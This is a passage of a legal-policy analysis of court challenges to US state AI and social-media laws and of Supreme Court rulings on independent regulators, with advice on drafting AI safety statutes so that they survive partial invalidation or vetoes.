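California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) became law in 2024. It bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These feeds choose other users' posts based on what the platform knows about the viewer. The act also required default settings for minors' accounts that limited notifications, hid like counts on posts in such feeds, and let only a minor's connections see that minor's posts. Each company had to report every year how many minors used its service and how many of their parents had opted out of the restrictions. Starting January 1, 2027, a company must treat users as minors unless it has reasonably determined that they are adults, under rules the Attorney General must write first.

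NetChoice challenged the act both on its face and as applied to its members. The trial judge blocked the notification limits and the annual reporting requirement, and California did not appeal. NetChoice appealed to have the rest blocked, and the appeals court suspended the whole act until it could rule.

On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted that suspension and blocked only one more provision, the rule on like counts. It held that the rule restricted speech based on its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. The private accounts rule was not based on content and survived a more lenient test. The challenge to the age rules was premature because nobody yet knew what they would require.

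NetChoice lost on the feed rules mainly because it lacked evidence. Some feeds may express a platform's views, while others may only respond to what users click on, and NetChoice had not shown how the law would affect the whole range of services. It also could not argue the point on behalf of its members, because each company's feed works differently. A company such as Meta or Google could still bring its own case with evidence about its feed.

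The court readily held that the like-count rule could be severed from the rest of the act. The like-count and private accounts rules were in separate numbered paragraphs, so the court could remove the first and keep the second. By contrast, the design code's ban on dark patterns put three prohibitions in one sentence, and the courts blocked all three.

Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the design code, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that legislators should regulate specific design features and avoid vague standards like "the best interests of children". The advice is sound on vagueness, since the court rejected NetChoice's claim that "addictive feed" was too vague. But precise wording will not save a rule that restricts speech. The court still blocked the like-count rule, which was clear and also regulated a specific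 feature.

### Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205)

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered systems used in "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and similar matters. It would have required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects, adopt risk-management policies and make disclosures to the Attorney General. Consumers would have received notices, explanations and a chance to appeal to a human. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

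Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law would force developers to rework their models' output to fit the state's views, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Its claims involved free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate trade.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It alleged that the disclosure duties compelled speech and that the rules against discrimination would push companies to consider race and sex. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI and the department argued the law violated developers' free speech rights by forcing them to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" on diversity, equity and inclusion into their systems. The law required steps against discrimination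 but explicitly allowed businesses to use AI in ways that promote diversity.

The department was acting on a December 2025 executive order in which President Donald Trump directed the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to act. The Colorado case was its first attempt in court.

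Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case on April 27, before the court reached a decision. The challengers and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had asked for the pause because legislators were likely to change the law. Chung's order gives xAI 28 days to request a preliminary injunction after the state adopts final rules under the act or any replacement. The state may not penalize or investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

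*Colorado AI law in flux*, by the law firm McDermott, describes this as an order blocking enforcement. That is accurate, but Colorado had consented to the order. Chung did not decide whether any part of the act was unconstitutional, so the question of severability never arose.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and it became law on May 14. It dropped or reduced these duties, going by McDermott's summary:

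- preventing AI systems from producing discriminatory results
- carrying out impact assessments
- making disclosures to the Attorney General
- giving the businesses that use a system details of how its developer evaluated it, governed its data and reduced the risk of discrimination
- telling people whenever they are dealing with an AI system, even if no important decision is involved
- explaining to a rejected applicant how much the AI contributed, the main reasons and the sources of the data

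Consumers must still receive notice when AI is involved in a consequential decision. If the decision is unfavorable, they must also receive a plain-language description of the AI's role within 30 days. They can correct their data and ask for human review. Developers still have to supply technical documentation. The new law divides liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems, and it adds a 60-day notice-and-cure provision that expires after three years.

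The lawsuit probably did not cause most of these changes. Polis and the technology industry had wanted a rewrite since 2024. On March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, a working group convened by Polis published a draft that already proposed removing the impact assessments and risk-management programs. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft aimed for a framework built around transparency. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the push for a rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration, which had threatened such suits months earlier. The suit may have added urgency, since legislators had only two weeks left in the session.

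The replacement roughly suggests how a severability dispute might have gone. If a court had struck the duty to prevent discrimination, Colorado would have had to show that legislators would still have wanted the consumer notices and human review. In 2026 they enacted those protections without that duty. But a court would have asked what the legislators of 2024 wanted, and they had made preventing discrimination the main purpose of the act.

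SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules were still in draft in late October 2026. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to give companies at least twelve months after the final rules to comply. Crenshaw's main complaint in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) is that the state offers only a statement that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which would not bind it later. EPIC and two other consumer groups want the rules to be stronger.

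McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. xAI's 28 days begin once the rules are final, so the first ruling on the merits of a Colorado AI law is unlikely before 2027. It is less clear whether the state's promise not to enforce the old act also covers the new one. Federal officials have continued to cite the repealed version. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that an administration proposal on state AI laws still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

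### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original does not show. The state can seek penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only one House member did not support it. It took effect on August 1, 2026.

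xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued three days before that date, claiming that the whole ban violated the First Amendment. In early September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. The company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case.

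The law stayed in force for only another month. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states, put it on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS. The hold does not show how the appeal will end, since the Ninth Circuit also suspended all of SB 976 during an appeal, and most of that act then took effect.

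Severability would probably matter less in Minnesota than in California. Minnesota's law consists mainly of one prohibition and its penalties, so little would remain if a court ruled the ban unconstitutional. A court could still uphold the ban for some images, such as sexual images of children, and block it for others.

### Suits that have not been filed

There is little sign of a lawsuit against SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers may object less to its duties than to those in the laws above. Many of the companies it covers already published safety frameworks, and suing over incident reports would attract bad publicity. The absence of a suit does not show that the law is valid.

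The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a developer wants a court to block it before then, Frank's ruling is a reason not to wait until the last few days. Even if no company sues, the Justice Department could do so under the December 2025 order, as it did in Colorado.

### Opinions, facts and regulators

Several of the blocked provisions required companies to disclose something, but that doesn't necessarily mean a state can demand facts and not opinions. The table lists the disclosure duties in these cases, along with the design code's reports and a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on. A judge denied xAI's request to block that law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

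| Duty | What the company had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AB 587, definitions and policies | Its position on hate speech, misinformation and similar categories | Permanently blocked |
| Design code, risk reports | Its judgment of what might harm children | Blocked while the case continues |
| AB 587, moderation figures | Numbers of flagged and removed posts in the same categories | Permanently blocked |
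| SB 976, annual report | Numbers of minor users and parental opt-outs | Blocked; the state did not appeal |
| AB 2839, labels | That satire or a candidate's own post was manipulated | Permanently blocked for three plaintiffs |
| AB 587, terms of service | Its own rules and how it enforces them | In force; the appeals court did not rule on it |
| Training data law | What it used to train its models | In force; on appeal |
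| SB 24-205, assessments and disclosures | Its judgment of discrimination risks | Repealed before any ruling |

Courts ruled on two duties to disclose opinions or assessments and blocked both. They also blocked three duties to disclose facts. Two of those three are special cases, because the AB 587 figures depended on politically disputed categories and the AB 2839 labels interfered with satire. The SB 976 report is harder to treat as an exception, because the number of minors using a service is not an opinion. But that ruling came from one trial judge, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

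The two cases on opinions are also weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be. The Ninth Circuit heard the AB 587 and design code appeals alongside each other in July 2024 and decided them less than three weeks apart, and both involved decisions about what people should see online. Every ruling in the table comes from California, and other federal appeals courts might rule differently. These cases are consistent with courts blocking duties to publish opinions more often, but they are far too few to establish that pattern.

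None of the cases involved a duty to report safety incidents to a regulator, which is central to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53's published frameworks are closer to what courts have blocked, because a developer must publicly explain how it assesses catastrophic risk. A challenger could compare them to the AB 587 definitions. California could answer that a framework describes how a company tests and controls its own product, which is more like the part of AB 587 that still stands. California has the stronger argument, since the Ninth Circuit objected to AB 587's forced opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A state's argument would be weaker if it required developers to explain which political or social views their models should avoid.

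## When the defect lies in the oversight body itself

A company can also challenge the body that enforces a law. It might argue that the wrong people chose the body's members, that the president or governor cannot dismiss them, or that nobody supervises their decisions. Since 2010 the US Supreme Court has accepted such arguments against several federal bodies. It has usually struck the clause that made the officials independent and left their powers intact, so the company that sued remained subject to the same regulator, now under closer political control. State courts apply their own constitutions, and a state body with unlawfully chosen members can lose all its powers.

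### Two regulators that lost their independence

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members but could remove them only for serious misconduct, such as a willful violation of securities law, and only after a formal hearing. The president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. An accounting firm that the board was investigating sued, together with an advocacy group.

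In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court majority held that two layers of protection from removal left the president without adequate control of the board. For example, the majority wrote, a president might lose confidence in a board member who cheats on taxes, but tax fraud was not among the grounds for removal.

The challengers wanted the Court to declare the whole board, the PCAOB, unlawful. The Court struck only the limits on removal, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. The act had no severability clause, but the Court found no evidence that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members lacked job protection. It recognized other possible cures, such as reducing the board to a "purely recommendatory panel", but left them to Congress because they required more rewriting of the act. The PCAOB (2010) announced on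 the day of the ruling that it would continue "without interruption". Bader, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, complained that the chief justice had taken judicial restraint to an extreme by leaving most of the act in place.

Ten years later the Court applied the same remedy to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau was run by a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that handles debt cases, which refused. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), five justices held that Congress could not give this protection to one person with so much power. Seven justices agreed that the remedy was to strike the protection and keep the bureau. Four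 of them thought the protection was lawful, but accepted that it should be severed if it was not.

This statute did have a severability clause. Seila Law argued that the clause was boilerplate because it covered an 848-page act and was almost 600 pages from the removal provision. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that legislators use boilerplate because its effect is predictable. He accepted that Congress had preferred an independent bureau to a dependent one, but said the question was whether it would have preferred a dependent bureau to none. Closing the bureau would have left other agencies with work they lacked the staff and money to do, and none of them could have enforced the act's new ban on unfair and deceptive financial practices.

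Seila Law won the constitutional argument but gained almost nothing from it. The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which found that an official whom the president could dismiss had since validly approved the demand, and enforced it.

The firm had also argued that Congress might not have given the bureau its own funding if it had known that the president would control it. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without a yearly appropriation, an arrangement designed to help keep it out of politics. Without the removal clause, the same arrangement shields an agency under presidential control from one of Congress's main ways of restraining it. The Court did not think this showed that Congress would have wanted no bureau, and it was probably right.

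### Arthrex and the missing supervisor

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned officials whose decisions no superior could correct. The secretary of commerce appoints administrative patent judges, who can cancel patents that the government should not have granted. They canceled a patent held by Arthrex, a medical device company. By statute, only the judges' own board could rehear a case, so no Senate-confirmed official could change the result. The Supreme Court held that officials appointed in this way could not make final decisions for the executive branch.

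The lower court had tried to cure the problem by removing the judges' job protection. The Supreme Court instead barred enforcement of the rule on rehearings to the extent that it stopped the director of the patent office, a Senate-confirmed official, from reviewing the judges' decisions. The judges kept their protection and went on deciding cases, but the director could now overrule them. Arthrex received only a chance to ask the acting director for review.

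Either ruling would have left the patent board running. The lower court's ruling would have let a superior fire a judge over a decision but not change the decision itself. The Supreme Court's ruling lets a superior change the decision, which seems less threatening to a judge's impartiality and more useful to a company with a good case.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 with five members, no more than three from one party. They serve seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for the same three causes as the consumer bureau's director. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those causes, and Slaughter sued.

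On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunals and sues companies for penalties. The majority considered all of this executive power. They reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

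The parties had not asked the Court to decide what should happen to the FTC's powers, and severability came up only in a footnote. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted a 1941 book on independent regulatory commissions, which said of the FTC that the ideas of a commission and of its independence were "inextricably bound together". The majority replied that this could matter only to severability. It noted that the Court's earlier decisions had severed the removal provision and kept the agency, and invited the dissenters to argue for a different result in a case that raised the question.

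The FTC keeps its powers for now, but the ruling weakens other parts of its design. As Sotomayor pointed out, the limit on seats for one party does little if a president can fire everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term can end on any day. When the Court ruled, only two of the five seats were filled.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but thought Congress would very possibly not have granted agencies such broad powers if it had expected the president to control them. Taking the powers back would be much harder than granting them, because a president could veto the bill and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to override. Such a severability ruling can leave legislators with an agency they would not have created and cannot easily change.

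On the same day, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) presents the ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A new federal AI commission would have no such history.

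### Whether to cut the power instead

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court had chosen the wrong remedy in the consumer bureau case. They would only have refused to enforce the demand against Seila Law. Thomas reasoned that the removal clause violated the Constitution only in combination with the power to enforce demands for documents, so taking away either one would have cured the violation. A severability clause does not specify which of two provisions to drop, so in his view the Court had guessed what Congress would have wanted. He also noted that the Court never explained in its 2010 decision why striking the tenure limits required less editing than the alternatives.

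Thomas's approach gives a successful challenger some relief. Under the majority's approach, the accounting firm still answered to the board and Seila Law still had to produce its documents. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) made relief even harder to get. The Court held that an official's unlawful job protection does not automatically void the official's actions, so a challenger has to show that the protection caused harm. Few companies will pay for a lawsuit if the likely result is only that the president can fire the regulator.

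Roberts answered that Congress would want judges to use "a scalpel rather than a bulldozer". If the Court had refused to enforce one of the bureau's demands, any company could have relied on that precedent to ignore the bureau until Congress passed a new law. Kavanaugh had raised the same problem in the robocall case. Borrowers would have lost the protection Congress created the bureau to provide because of a clause about the director's job.

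The majority's remedy is easier to defend for the accounting board and the consumer bureau than for the FTC. Nobody showed that Congress had made independence a condition of creating the first two, and one of their statutes had a severability clause. The historical evidence that Congress set such a condition is stronger for the FTC. Even so, few of the FTC's defenders would prefer to abolish it, and the dissenters did not ask for that.

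### When legislators or private groups choose the members

When a court strikes down a removal clause, the same officials stay in their jobs. Unlawful appointments are a harder problem, because striking down the appointment clause may leave nobody to do the work. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court held that a commission chosen this way could not make rules or sue. The commission could still gather and publish information, because Congress can do that work itself. The Court delayed the effect of its ruling to give Congress time to change the appointments, which Congress did that year.

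These federal decisions do not control how a state chooses its own officials. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting on the main question in the consumer bureau case, noted that many early states limited their governors' power to remove officials, even though their constitutions granted executive power in words similar to the federal Constitution's. Most states now elect their attorney general separately, so their governors do not control all enforcement. The *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to the state attorneys general who enforce California's and Texas's AI laws.

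North Carolina's courts have been strict about legislators' role in commissions. In *State ex rel. Wallace v. Bone* (1982), the state's Supreme Court struck down a provision that gave legislators four seats on the Environmental Management Commission. The commission continued with its other members. In *State ex rel. McCrory v. Berger* (2016), the legislature had given itself the power to appoint most voting members of three commissions, including one overseeing the cleanup of coal ash from power plants. The governor could remove the members only for cause. The court held that this left the governor too little control over people who carried out the law.

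The court did not write a new appointment method. Governor Pat McCrory disbanded the coal ash commission, vetoed a bill to re-create it, and then agreed with legislators on a law that left the commission's decisions to the state's environment department. The ash still had to be cleaned up, but without an independent body to supervise the work.

California's Supreme Court was more lenient in *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005). Legislative leaders choose eight of the commission's twelve voting members, and could once dismiss them at any time. After an appeals court found this arrangement unconstitutional, the legislature gave those members fixed terms, and the Supreme Court upheld the commission in that form. The fixed terms made the members more independent of the legislature, whereas federal courts have reduced the independence of bodies they found too insulated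 from control.

A law can also be defective because it gives a private body too much public power. The Texas Supreme Court found this defect in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), which concerned a foundation run by a board that cotton growers elected. The foundation could charge growers fees and have infested crops destroyed. Later that year, the legislature put the foundation under the state agriculture department, and the program continued.

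### Which AI bodies are exposed

An office inside an existing department, such as New York's new AI office, has the least independence for a court to remove, because its staff already answer to a department head whom the governor chooses. A federal office of this kind is at slightly more risk. If its officials could issue final decisions that no Senate-confirmed superior could review, a company could rely on *Arthrex* to challenge them. The Congressional Research Service also thinks *Slaughter* leaves open whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom a department head appoints.

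An expert board with fixed terms is much more vulnerable to legal challenge under federal law. If Congress gave one the power to license AI models or fine developers, a court would probably strike down the members' protection from removal, leaving the president in control of the licenses. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service notes, though such rules can also stop a board from acting.

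The outcome is less clear for a board that only investigated AI accidents and published its findings. The Supreme Court left room in *Slaughter* for bodies with investigative and informational powers. But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to come under full presidential control.

The validity of a state board depends more on who appoints its members. In Texas, the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, and the House speaker together choose four of the AI council's seven members. A challenge to the council's membership would be weak because the council cannot make binding rules and so carries out little of the law. The appointments would matter far more if a later legislature let the council approve or ban AI systems. In California, legislative leaders choose six of the 14 members of SB 53's computing consortium,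 which only plans and recommends. The Coastal Commission decision suggests that even a body with more power could survive a challenge to that membership in California.

A legislative task force is safe for a similar reason. Washington's vetoed task force on facial recognition would have had four legislators among its 21 members, but it would have had only the power to study and recommend. If it could also have approved police systems, a court following North Carolina's approach could have removed the legislators' seats.

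| Body | Main defect to expect | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Office inside a department | Final decisions that no superior can review | The office, with a superior able to overrule it |
| Federal board with enforcement powers | Members whom the president cannot dismiss | The board and its powers, under presidential control |
| State board chosen mainly by legislators | Too little control by the governor, in some states | The companies' duties, but perhaps no working board |
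| Task force with legislators as members | None if it only advises; executive power if it approves or enforces | The task force without the legislators, or with advice as its only role |
| Private body that certifies AI models | Too much public power in private hands | The duties, once a state agency can supervise or replace the certifier |

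## Drafting an AI safety law that still works after losing a part

Washington's governor can veto individual sections of an ordinary bill, but nothing smaller. A court can strike a single subsection or clause, as long as the rest still reads properly and works. A drafter can therefore put two provisions in separate subsections of the same section, so that the governor can't veto only one of them but a court can strike one and keep the other.

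Four recent laws show how legislatures have handled these choices: SB 53; the amended RAISE Act; the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026); and HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). None of these states has a section veto, so the drafters had little reason to plan for one. They still had to decide on severability, money and enforcement, and they chose quite different wording.

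| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 26-189 (Colorado) | HB 149 (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severability clause | "The provisions of this act are severable"; also covers applications of the act | Confines a ruling to the part "directly involved in the controversy"; does not mention applications | None | None |
| Money | Computing consortium "operative only upon an appropriation"; nothing for the agency that receives reports | Large developers pay the costs "in pro rata shares" | $46,190 from the general fund | Agencies may skip a duty unless "money is specifically appropriated" for it |
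| Enforcement | Penalty suits "brought only by the Attorney General"; employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general; the new office can also fine developers that fail to register | "Exclusively by the attorney general" | Attorney general has "exclusive authority", apart from extra sanctions by licensing agencies |
| Cure period | None | None | 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days, with no end date |

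### Where to put the oversight body

The facial recognition task force that Washington's governor vetoed in 2020 had its own section, and nothing else in the law depended on it. A drafter can discourage such a veto by putting the oversight body in the same section as something the governor wants. One provision of SB 53 that would suit this purpose lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule, which developers can then choose to follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. New York's new office has a similar power, though developers must still send it copies of their federal reports.

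Companies that operate nationally have an interest in avoiding duplicate reports. If one section both created the office and gave it the power to spare them this duplication, a governor who vetoed the office would also take that option away from companies. But a determined governor may still veto the section, and the law would then lose both the office and the power.

Washington's courts limit this tactic. Under *Lowry*, they accept the legislature's section breaks unless legislators obviously arranged them to defeat a veto. Makings quotes the court's explanation that drafting loses this protection when it "so alters the natural sequences and divisions of a bill" that it gets around the governor's power. Makings cites that ruling to explain how Governor Ferguson could veto two subsections of a 2025 tax bill and keep the rest of the section, which was a list of repealed tax preferences much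 like the list of repeals in *Lowry*. A section that combined an AI office with an unrelated tax credit would be vulnerable to a partial veto for the same reason. A court would have little reason to separate an office from its own powers, because they belong together.

The RAISE Act goes further, probably by accident. No section creates the new office, which appears only in the definitions, as "an office within the department of financial services" that implements the law. Under a section veto, a governor could remove the office only by striking every definition in the act. A Washington court might well find it odd for a list of definitions to create an agency. The act also does not specify who leads the office or how many staff it needs.

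Legislators sometimes create a body in the budget instead. In Washington, the governor can veto a single budget proviso, and courts can void one. In the 1999 case over child care copayments, the state's Supreme Court also held the copayment schedule void because it was substantive law in a budget bill, according to the text on FindLaw. A lasting duty on AI companies in a budget bill would probably be void for the same reason.

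### Appropriations and fees

A governor can object to an unfunded body, as Washington's governors have done repeatedly. Drafters can answer this objection by making the body's creation conditional on funding, as Washington did with its 2024 AI task force and California did with SB 53's computing consortium. But legislators can then prevent the body from ever forming by not funding it.

Texas put a funding condition on every agency duty in its act, which may have weakened enforcement. The attorney general must set up an online complaint page, and may demand documents from a company under the act after receiving a complaint through that page. If the legislature appropriates nothing for the page, the attorney general's office could argue that it does not have to build it. Without the page, nobody could file the complaint needed for a demand. The attorney general could still sue, and could pay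 for the page from other funds. Even so, a funding condition should not cover a step that enforcement depends on.

Colorado's act included a small appropriation, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position. The governor could have vetoed that money without affecting the attorney general's power to sue. A Wisconsin drafter should put any appropriation in a separate bill, because including one would expose the whole act to the partial veto.

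New York's fee does the most to protect the office, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without "paying the required share" of the law's running costs. The fee has three drawbacks. The office depends on a few companies that it oversees. A company could challenge the fee in court, and in a state such as Washington, a court that strikes down the fee might also strike down more of the law if the office has no other source of money. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting the office use other available money. Finally, where a state constitution requires legislators to appropriate fee income before an agency spends it, a governor can still veto that appropriation.

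### Reports to a regulator and published assessments

The California rulings support separating these duties, since courts blocked duties to give opinions on contested subjects but left some factual duties in place. The evidence is limited, and courts also blocked the design code's requirement for risk reports even though the reports were confidential. Still, separate sections have little downside and make it easier for a court to strike one duty and keep the others.

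SB 53 only partly separates its publication duties from its duties to report to the state. Incident reports have their own section, but the duty to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use is in the same section as the rules on published frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose those risk assessments publicly, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the change to confidential summaries among the amendments. If a court objected to the published frameworks and blocked the whole section, the state would lose the confidential summaries too.

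New York moved the duty to send these summaries into its reporting section, which is a better place for it. But the clause exempting them from public records requests still refers to the section on published documents, where California has the duty. Someone who requested the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. New York would probably win because the intended meaning is clear, but its drafters could have avoided the mistake by putting the exemption next to the duty and referring only to "this section".

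The penalty clauses in both laws are good models because they list violations as alternatives: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow one's own framework. If a court struck one duty, the penalties for the others would still make sense.

In Washington, a drafter who gives each duty its own section also lets the governor veto each one separately. The risk is probably worth taking for duties on companies, which the state's governors have rarely vetoed in recent years.

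### The cure period and enforcement

Colorado's penalties come from the state's general consumer protection law and, unlike those in Texas, are not tied to the cure period. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum at $20,000 per violation. The cure period is in one subsection that does not depend on any particular disclosure duty. It applies only if the attorney general, who can skip it for knowing or repeated violations, considers a cure possible.

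Colorado's cure-period subsection repeals itself on January 1, 2030. The expiry date would be useful evidence in a severability dispute because it shows that legislators were willing to let the rest of the law operate without a cure period. The design code's defenders have no such evidence. A company could reply that Colorado's legislators wanted three years of leniency first, but that argument is weaker than claiming they would never have accepted the law without a cure period.

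Colorado's drafters apparently made a mistake by putting the attorney general's yearly enforcement report in the same subsection, so it expires too. The reports begin in January 2028, so legislators will receive only two. The rule letting a court reduce a penalty if the company fixed the problem within 60 days also expires in 2030. Both provisions belong elsewhere in the enforcement section.

Leaving out the cure period, as California and New York did, avoids the problem. But companies usually want one, and a sponsor may need to include one to pass the bill.

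All four laws rely mainly on the attorney general, who may be less subject to a governor's instructions than a state department is. In his signing message for the Texas act, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement of AI rules, executive agencies were to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. An instruction like that could halt work in a department under the governor, but Texans elect their attorney general separately.

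A second way to enforce a law is useful only if it does not depend on the main one. Under SB 53, whistleblowers can sue without the attorney general. In New York, the office can fine developers that fail to register, after notice and a hearing. Texas lets licensing agencies suspend a license or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a violation has been found under the penalty section and the attorney general has recommended action. If the penalty section were removed, the agencies would lose this power too.

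### Findings that fit the parts

SB 53's findings describe whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments" and separately explain the purpose of incident reports. One of the four purposes Texas lists for its AI rules is to give notice when state agencies use AI. That stated purpose would help the state keep the agency disclosure rule if a court struck the prohibitions on companies. SB 26-189 has no general findings, so Colorado would have to rely on the act's structure and the legislative record to defend the remaining provisions.

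A careful drafter would give each duty its own purpose and state that legislators would have enacted each one without the others. New York copied California's finding that timely incident reports are "essential". The word is harmless in these findings because they explain what the reports are essential for, but it would be risky to call one part essential to the whole act. Findings are easy to write, but they help only if they are true. If sponsors traded a local preemption clause for a reporting duty, a finding that the two were independent would be false, and a judge could learn that from the debates.

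### Severability, inseverability and fallback wording

The severability clause in California's SB 53 covers any provision "or its application", while New York's lists units of text, from a clause up to a section, and leaves out applications. If a court held that the duty to publish a framework was unconstitutional for only one kind of developer, California's clause would directly support keeping the duty for everyone else. In New York, that would depend on the courts' general approach to severability.

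Colorado and Texas have general severability statutes. A 1972 decision summarized in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021) confirms that Colorado's covers any act without a specific severability provision. But that statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *C.R.S. Section 2-4-204*, refers only to provisions. Other Colorado laws have their own clauses, such as the Colorado General Assembly's *C.R.S. Section 24-54.8-204*, which also protects applications to other people and circumstances. SB 26-189 would have benefited from a similar clause because it covers employers, landlords, lenders, schools and hospitals. xAI's lawsuit may soon make such a clause relevant, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the act beyond January 1, 2027.

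Washington's 1933 liquor law included a more useful kind of clause. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 66.98.020* addresses what legislators would have done with the rest of the law if they had considered the invalidity "at the time of the enactment", which is the question courts must answer under California's volitional test. A modern version could also name the parts most likely to fail.

Two of the laws also contain clauses that limit their scope before a court has to. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both acts likely targets of the federal campaign against state AI laws. The Texas law forbids reading its main chapter to impose a requirement that harms anyone's rights, including free speech. That wording is so broad that companies may struggle to tell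 what it excuses them from.

None of the four laws has an inseverability clause, although SB 53 and the Texas act need one. Both bar local AI rules, though SB 53 bars only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a court struck down the state duties, those bans could survive and leave a gap that neither the state nor a city could fill. A single sentence could lift the ban on local rules for any subject where the state duty is no longer enforceable. The drawback is that companies might have to deal with local rules while a case is pending. An inseverability clause covering the whole act would be a mistake because a challenger could defeat every part by winning on one.

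None of them has a true fallback provision either. The federal-equivalence option comes closest, but it depends on a developer's choice, not a court ruling. A fallback for a requirement to publish a risk assessment might require developers to list the tests they ran and the results. It should take effect when a court issues a preliminary injunction, not only after a final judgment. Courts have blocked the design code's reports since 2023 without a final judgment, so a fallback that waited for one would still not be in force.

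In free speech cases decided under strict scrutiny, a challenger could cite a fallback as a less restrictive rule that legislators had already found acceptable. A legislative finding that explains what the fallback would fail to achieve might help, but this risk is a good reason to use fallbacks only for the duties most vulnerable to legal challenge.

### A model act in ten sections

The two drafts in the table cover the same ten subjects. The weak draft combines mistakes from real laws. The example assumes a state with Washington's section veto and California's severability test.

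| Section | Weak draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Findings | Calls the safety report "essential" to the whole act | Gives each duty its own purpose and says legislators would have passed each alone |
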